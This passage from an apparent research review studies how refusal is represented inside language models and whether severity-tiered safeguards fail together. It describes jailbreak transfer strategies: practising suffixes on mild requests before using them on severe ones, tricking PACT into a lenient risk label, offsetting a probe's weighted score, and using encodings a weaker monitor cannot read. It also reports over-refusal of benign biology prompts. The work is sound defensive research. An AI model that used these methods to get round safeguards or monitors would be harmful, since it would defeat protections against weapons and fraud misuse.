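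The largest of these directions predicted refusal well in the later layers. Several smaller ones responded to particular ways of framing a request. One was associated with words such as "imagine" and "fictional", and another with asking the model to play a version of ChatGPT. These smaller directions distinguish styles of request rather than topics of harm, as might be expected from a training set that consisted largely of jailbreaks using such framings.

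Some of the smaller directions strengthened the dominant one in later layers, and others weakened it. A suffix that presents a fraud request as fiction might therefore also work on a weapons request by acting on a component for fiction, even if the two harms activated different features elsewhere. Pan and colleagues also found that the number of important directions varied by layer. When the model was trained on example refusals, one direction accounted for almost all of the change in the first ten layers, but more were important around layer 20. Refusal can thus appear to have one component or several, depending on which layer researchers measure.

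### How the wording of refusals shapes the geometry

Refusals of different harms could also share a direction because developers train models to begin them with the same words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Training a model to begin an answer with a particular token pushes the final activation towards the vector that produces that token. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for fraud and weapons requests towards the same vector, even if the requests have nothing in common.

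Labunets measured how concentrated such changes are by their stable rank. If the changes have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on along perpendicular directions, with σ₁ the largest, the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, so most of the change lies along one direction. Three equal strengths give 3. For the table of first words that the model is trained to produce, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", 2 if half do, and 8 if eight different first words are equally common.

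The training signal for refusals resembled the refusal direction. Training steps towards refusals moved activations along it, while steps towards compliance or random words moved them the opposite way. The differences between harmful requests and the average harmless one had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. The base model refused so rarely that ablation had little to remove, but it had a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the earlier evidence from OLMo 3 that later training builds much of the refusal mechanism.

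Labunets then trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that opened with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words. Labunets compared the models at the first point in training where each one's refusal rate reached at least 60 percent, so that they started from similar levels of refusal. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the refusal activations rose, and removing one direction reduced refusal by less. In a separate analysis without new training, groups of harmful requests whose reference refusals began in more varied ways showed the same pattern.

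If this holds more widely, whether refusal has one mechanism or many depends partly on training. In tests by Joad and colleagues, removing the XSTest direction stopped 92 percent of refusals in Qwen but only 1 percent in Gemma, although the models are similar in size. They differ in many ways besides the wording of their training examples, so the contrast does not confirm Labunets's explanation.

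Refusal could gain dimensions without becoming more harm-specific. Labunets assigned the openings at random to questions on one subject, so the additional dimensions could not have represented different harms. They would be more likely to represent different harms if developers used one kind of refusal for fraud and another for weapons. To test this, experimenters could train one model with openings assigned at random and another with openings that depend on the harm, then compare how well suffixes carry over between harms in each.

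The wording of refusals varies somewhat between harms. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found expressions of empathy or solidarity in 23 percent of refusals about sex-related crimes and 8 percent of those about hate. Wording has also changed over time. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 percent of refusals, compared with 0 to 4 percent by early 2026. This change is a reason not to assume that current models have the same geometry as older open models, which used stock apologies. Refusals without apologies are not necessarily more varied, though, since they could all begin with some other phrase.

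The chemistry experiment is also small, and it tested removing one direction, not several together. Labunets did not test whether varied openings make suffixes less effective or less likely to carry over. A suffix that crowds out the request could still work regardless of how many components refusal has.

### Do any of these components follow severity?

The categories in these studies differ in severity, but also in vocabulary, explicitness and how consistently models refuse them. Yeo and colleagues found one possible sign that severity has an effect. When they suppressed all 20 features, both models gave the fewest harmful answers to requests involving child abuse and adult content. The researchers suggest that these requests are especially extreme. This could mean that refusal of severe harms also relies on something outside the features they found.

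Severity is a poor explanation for why adult content is hard to jailbreak, though, because that category includes adult-themed humour, while physical harm includes making weapons. Models may have learned to refuse sexual requests consistently, or a small model may produce a weak answer that the classifier does not count as harmful. Jia and colleagues also found pornography requests harder to jailbreak than fraud requests.

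In the experiments by Park and colleagues, the size of a category's effect did not follow severity either. The harm-specific component for adult content affected judgements of harm much more than the one for physical harm did. This fits the earlier evidence that models respond more to how openly harmful a request sounds than to how much damage it could do. The result does not rule out a component for severity, because each category's average mixes mild and severe requests.

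Researchers could isolate such a component with the method that Park and colleagues used, by pairing severe requests with mild ones on the same topic rather than harmful requests with harmless ones. One pair might be sabotaging a hospital's power supply and sabotaging a neighbour's heating. They would average the differences, subtract the part along the general harm direction, and check whether the remainder was similar across topics. They could then add the remainder to mild requests to test whether it can strengthen refusal, and remove it from severe requests to test whether it is what blocks suffixes found on mild ones.

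## What follows for defences tiered by severity

Developers guard some harms more strictly than others, partly because stricter safeguards tend to block more harmless requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of the hazardous prompts, 96.4 percent, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the benign ones. A severity-tiered defence limits this over-refusal to requests that resemble the worst harms. It works as intended only if inputs that defeat the safeguards for minor harms usually fail against those for severe ones. The evidence for a shared core of refusal gives reason to doubt that these inputs usually fail.

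### How developers build tiers

One way to build a tier is to train a model to treat some harms more strictly. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to follow a two-tier system called PACT. Before answering, the model writes down which risk the request involves. If the risk is on a fixed critical list, the model refuses or redirects the user to something safer, and the company deploying it cannot change this. For other risks, the company can choose whether the model complies, redirects or refuses. The critical list puts financial fraud in the same tier as biological weapons.

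Across five public test collections, PACT gave safe answers 95.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.8 percent for the original model. On WildJailbreak, the hardest of the five for PACT, the rate was 87.6 percent. Si and colleagues also tested critical-risk requests that a company's settings allowed. The fixed tier produced safe answers 99.4 percent of the time on their own test and 83.3 percent on another, which probably contained about a dozen such requests.

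But both tiers depend on the same written label. If an input makes the model label a weapon request as harmless, the request goes to the lenient tier instead of the strict one. Si and colleagues list label manipulation as an open problem.

Developers can also add a classifier that covers only the gravest harms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on the guarded model's activations checks every exchange while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier built from a smaller Claude model also reads the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks it. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the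 classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts looking for a single strategy that would get it to answer eight weapons questions in detail. They found one that worked on more than five questions and none that worked on all eight. An older version of the system had yielded 13 strategies that worked on more than five questions in 695,000 attempts, and four of those worked on all eight. At the rate of 13 in 695,000, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, so the evidence of improvement is fairly weak. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal attacks on an intermediate version, although the programme's own red-teamers had found none that worked on all eight.

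Some tiers apply to users instead of requests. Marshall and colleagues propose withholding the most dangerous biology from the general public, giving verified researchers access to a middle tier and leaving the rest open to everyone. Companies can also detect and ban malicious users, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

A model can also limit the harm in its answer instead of refusing outright. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages this with the graded reward described earlier. Under the accompanying policy, a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview but no usable instructions. Softer answers can be less safe. When Si and colleagues set PACT's strict tier to redirect users instead of refusing, average helpfulness rose from 0.169 to 0.259 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the share of safe answers fell from 98.4 to 95.9 percent.

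### When safeguards fail together

Suppose testers try the same adversarial inputs on two safeguards, one for petty harms and one for severe harms. Suppose also that the petty-harm safeguard fails on 5 percent of the inputs and the severe-harm safeguard on 2 percent. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.1 percent of the inputs (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). If the failures are nested, so that every input that defeats the severe-harm safeguard also defeats the petty-harm one, both fail on 2 percent.

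| Relation between failures | Both fail | Severe-harm safeguard fails after the other failed | Severe-harm safeguard fails after the other held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Partly overlapping | 0.5% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Nested | 2% | 40% | 0% |

If both safeguards protected the same request, harmful answers would be 20 times as common with nested failures as with independent ones. When they protect different requests, the danger is that an input that defeats one is more likely to defeat the other. With nested failures, an input that has worked on a mild request has a 40 percent chance of working on a severe one, because 5 percent of inputs work on the mild request and 2 percent work on both.

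Someone who doesn't know how the failures are related should still raise their estimate that the severe-harm safeguard will fail after an input succeeds on a mild request. If they think independence and nesting are equally likely, their estimate before any test should be 2 percent, since both possibilities give that rate. After the success, it becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 21 percent. Even if they give nesting only a 10 percent chance, it rises to 5.8 percent.

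Failures can also be correlated without a shared mechanism. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who defeat the safeguard on mild requests 9 percent of the time and the one on severe requests 3.8 percent of the time. The other half come from unskilled attackers, whose rates are 1 and 0.2 percent. The averages are still 5 and 2 percent. Even if the safeguards fail independently within each group, a success on a mild request raises the chance of success on a severe one from 2 to 3.4 percent, because the attacker is probably skilled.

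Refusals can also overlap because some requests are more obviously dangerous than others. Marshall and colleagues found that strict models tended to refuse nearly everything that laxer ones refused. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 refused 52.3 percent of the hazardous prompts, Grok 4.20 refused 68.0 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 95.0 percent. If the refusals had been independent, at least one of the four models would have answered about 75 percent of the prompts. If each model had refused everything that the laxer ones refused, the figure would have been about 48 percent, the share that GPT-5.5 answered. The actual figure was around 60 percent, though the comparison is rough because the researchers counted a prompt as answered if a model refused it no more than six times in ten. These models come from different companies, so the overlap probably comes more from the prompts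 than from any shared mechanism.

### Practising on the lower tier

Tiers inside one model are most exposed if they depend on the same refusal mechanism. In the threshold model, stricter training might raise a weapon request's score from 9 to 12, so a suffix needs a push of 7 instead of 4 to bring it down to the threshold of 5. That makes the weapon request harder to jailbreak, but a suffix found on a scam request will still work if its push is large enough. If the suffix crowds out the request, the stricter training may not help at all, because little information about the weapon reaches the tokens where refusal forms.

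An attacker could therefore develop inputs on mild requests, which the company watches less closely, and try only the successful ones on severe requests. Suppose the severe tier bans an account after ten failed attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds 18 percent of the time. If failures are nested and the attacker uses only inputs that have already defeated the lower tier, each has a 40 percent chance, and at least one succeeds 99.4 percent of the time. The ban then stops almost no attackers, even though neither safeguard's overall failure rate has changed.

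Real systems do not seem to be this badly nested. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), reported that AISI needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harms. If the quick attacks had also worked on biological requests, the testers would not have needed five hours. Davies attributes such differences more to companies' targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training, than to models becoming more capable. The figures don't show whether a working attack on other harms shortened the five hours. Testers could find out by giving one group such an attack to start from and having another start from nothing, as in the warm-start experiments.

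A model can also answer harmful requests in a strict tier without any attack. AISI found that some malicious requests in a guarded category got direct answers. In BioTIER, one theme, left unnamed for safety, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme.

### How independent is a separate classifier?

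A separate classifier has its own weights, so a suffix that suppresses refusal in the guarded model may not affect the classifier. This makes the classifier more likely to fail independently than a second tier of training in the same model. But a classifier trained on similar data may miss the same unusual requests, and it can have adversarial inputs of its own. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked five guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen text for safety, using only content that all five had flagged without an attack. The average attack success rate ranged from 19.8 percent against the most robust guardrail to 92.8 percent against the least robust.

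A classifier may also be less capable than the model it guards. AISI notes that an attacker and a model could converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor cannot interpret. The monitor would then fail even on a severe request, though for reasons unrelated to refusal.

A suffix alters the same activations that a probe on the guarded model reads, so a probe that depended on the refusal direction would tend to fail when refusal failed. For example, most of the indirectly worded harmful requests that Gemma 4 answered fell below the cut-off Karne set for his refusal score. Used as a monitor, that score would add little protection on harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

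Cunningham and colleagues' probe has a better chance of catching what refusal misses. They trained it to recognise harmful exchanges rather than refusals, and it uses activations from every layer. It keeps checking as the model writes its answer, when signs of harm can reappear even after a successful attack. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, a version of the probe let through about 1.4 percent of attacks. Its scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

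This is good evidence that a probe can add something to a classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how often the probe fails when the model's own refusal fails. The correlation also covers all the attempts, while safety depends on the few that get through. Finally, the red-teaming exchanges were a fixed collection, so the attackers had not adapted their inputs to the probe.

Whether independent failures help depends on how developers connect the detectors. In Anthropic's system, the classifier reads only what the probe passes on, so an attack gets through if the probe misses it or if the combined score is too low. Suppose the probe misses 1 percent of attacks and the combined score would miss 2 percent. If the failures are independent, 2.98 percent of attacks get through. If they are nested, so that the combined score would also miss every attack the probe misses, only 2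 percent do. Nesting is therefore better within this system, but independence still matters between the system as a whole and the model's own refusal, because a harmful answer requires both to fail.

The probe also has the larger weight in the combined score, 0.55 compared with 0.45 for the classifier. An input that lowers the probe's score by 4 points cancels a rise of about 4.9 points in the classifier's score. So if a suffix developed on mild requests lowers the probe's score, the classifier may be unable to make up for it.

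Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data avoids much of this problem, because a model cannot provide information it never learned, even if refusal fails completely. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes such filtering as one of five main safeguard practices. AISI reports early evidence that filtering can remove harmful capabilities while preserving harmless ones, but how precisely it does this in practice remains unclear. Filtering is also better suited to narrow weapons knowledge than to fraud, which requires little beyond ordinary writing skills.

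Damping the strongest attention contributions could protect both tiers, since it does not depend on the topic of the request. More varied refusal training might also make suffixes less likely to carry over from mild requests to severe ones, but its effect on suffixes is still unknown.

### Watching the lower tier

If attackers can practise on petty requests, companies need to monitor those requests for signs of an attack, even when they would do little harm. An attacker with a 5 percent success rate makes about 20 attempts for each success, and the other 19 leave refusals or flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) reported that attacks found through a graded search defeated deployed classifiers and carried over to unseen requests. It recommended monitoring batches of interactions as well as single ones.

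Counting flags per account can distinguish attackers from ordinary users much better than a single flag can. Suppose a detector flags 0.05 percent of ordinary requests at random. An ordinary account that sends 1,000 requests averages half a flag and has about a 0.02 percent chance of getting five or more. If the detector flagged every failed attempt, an attacker whose attempts fail 95 percent of the time would usually reach five flags within six attempts.

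Some users would get more false flags than others. A novelist or a security researcher might collect many, while an attacker could spread attempts over several accounts. Looking for meaningless strings would flag fewer innocent people, but it would miss readable suffixes, such as those that present a request as fiction. Closer monitoring of petty requests also means more surveillance of ordinary users, which is harder to justify when the harm is small.

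None of this works for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. AISI notes that users can disable external monitors on these models and cheaply remove the trained refusals. They could also practise attacks on them unobserved, although in earlier results suffixes often transferred poorly between different developers' models.

### Are severe harms better protected?

Kang and colleagues found that guardrail models resisted attacks better on high-severity categories than on low-severity ones. Attacks almost never succeeded against WildGuard, the most robust of the five models, in the high-severity categories. This is evidence that attacks do not work equally well at every level of severity.

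However, they showed this only for content related to the EU AI Act, and they counted a category as severe if the Act prohibits the practice. The severe categories include deception and subliminal manipulation, and the milder ones include insurance bias and market manipulation. A practice's legal status may not match how much harm it does, since market manipulation can cost many people their savings. Kang and colleagues also suggest that the prohibited categories have clearer meanings, so the guardrails may be responding to how obvious a violation is. The guardrails only classify text, so the result does not show how refusal works inside a chat model.

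The severe-harm safeguard can also have a lower failure rate even when its failures are completely nested, meaning that every input that defeats it also defeats the other safeguard. This is the case in the invented example, where it fails less than half as often as the other. The published success rates for each category do not show how far the failures overlap.

Safe-completion training provides a different kind of contrary evidence, which concerns how harmful an answer is once a safeguard has failed. In Yuan and colleagues' test of 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automated grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent for o3, which had the older refusal training.

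GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained a matched pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Unsafe answers again tended to be less harmful with the new method. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They judged 33 percent fewer answers clearly unsafe with the new method in the matched comparison, and 50 percent fewer for GPT-5 than for o3. On openly malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the automated grader found slightly more unsafe answers with the new method, but Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe.

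The main set of about 9,000 prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and the researchers did not add adversarial suffixes. The results show that training can reduce the damage from a model's ordinary mistakes, but it may not do so under attack. A suffix that suppresses refusal might leave intact the model's tendency to withhold dangerous details. A suffix found on a scam request might then get only a vague answer to a weapons request. But the suffix might suppress both refusal and withholding, since GPT-5 learned them in the same training. Researchers could test this by grading how harmful the answers are when a suffix found on a mild request is used on a severe one.

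### Testing whether tiers fail together

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Separate failure rates for each topic are not enough to assess a tiered defence. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7 percent chance of breaking in one attempt on chemical weapons and 6.2 percent on biological weapons. If both rates came from the same set of attacks, the share that broke both could be anywhere from zero to 5.7 percent. If the failures were independent, it would be about 0.35 percent.

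*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a hint of how far attacks carry over. It estimates the cost of finding an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, this cost was $24 for cyberattacks alone and $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested, including chemical and biological weapons, so covering the other domains added fairly little. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. All of these domains are severe, though, so the estimates do not show how much an attack found on petty requests would help with severe ones.

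A direct test would be to try inputs developed on mild requests, unchanged, on severe requests with all of the system's safeguards running. Testers would report the severe tier's failure rate separately for inputs that had succeeded on the mild request and those that had not. They would compare inputs from the same attacker and requests that are equally obvious, so that differences in skill or wording are not mistaken for a shared mechanism. Repeating the test with the separate classifier switched off would show how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusal. Testers should also use the successful inputs as starting points for new attacks on severe requests, because an input that fails unchanged might still save an attacker time.

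A large company could run this test. To show with 95 percent confidence that the severe tier fails on less than 2 percent of the inputs that defeated the lower tier, testers would need about 149 such inputs and no failures among them. If 5 percent of attempts on mild requests succeed, they would need about 3,000 attempts to find that many, compared with the 198,000 in Anthropic's red-teaming. They would need more if many of the inputs were variants of one another.

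Companies would have to repeat the test, because safeguards can change within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous biology prompts rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. The share of Gemini's refusals that came from the filters around the model, rather than the model itself, went from none to nearly all. A change like this could make the tiers' failures either more independent or less so, even if the model stayed the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeating the refusal measurements regularly, and testers could run a small set of mild and severe requests on the same schedule.
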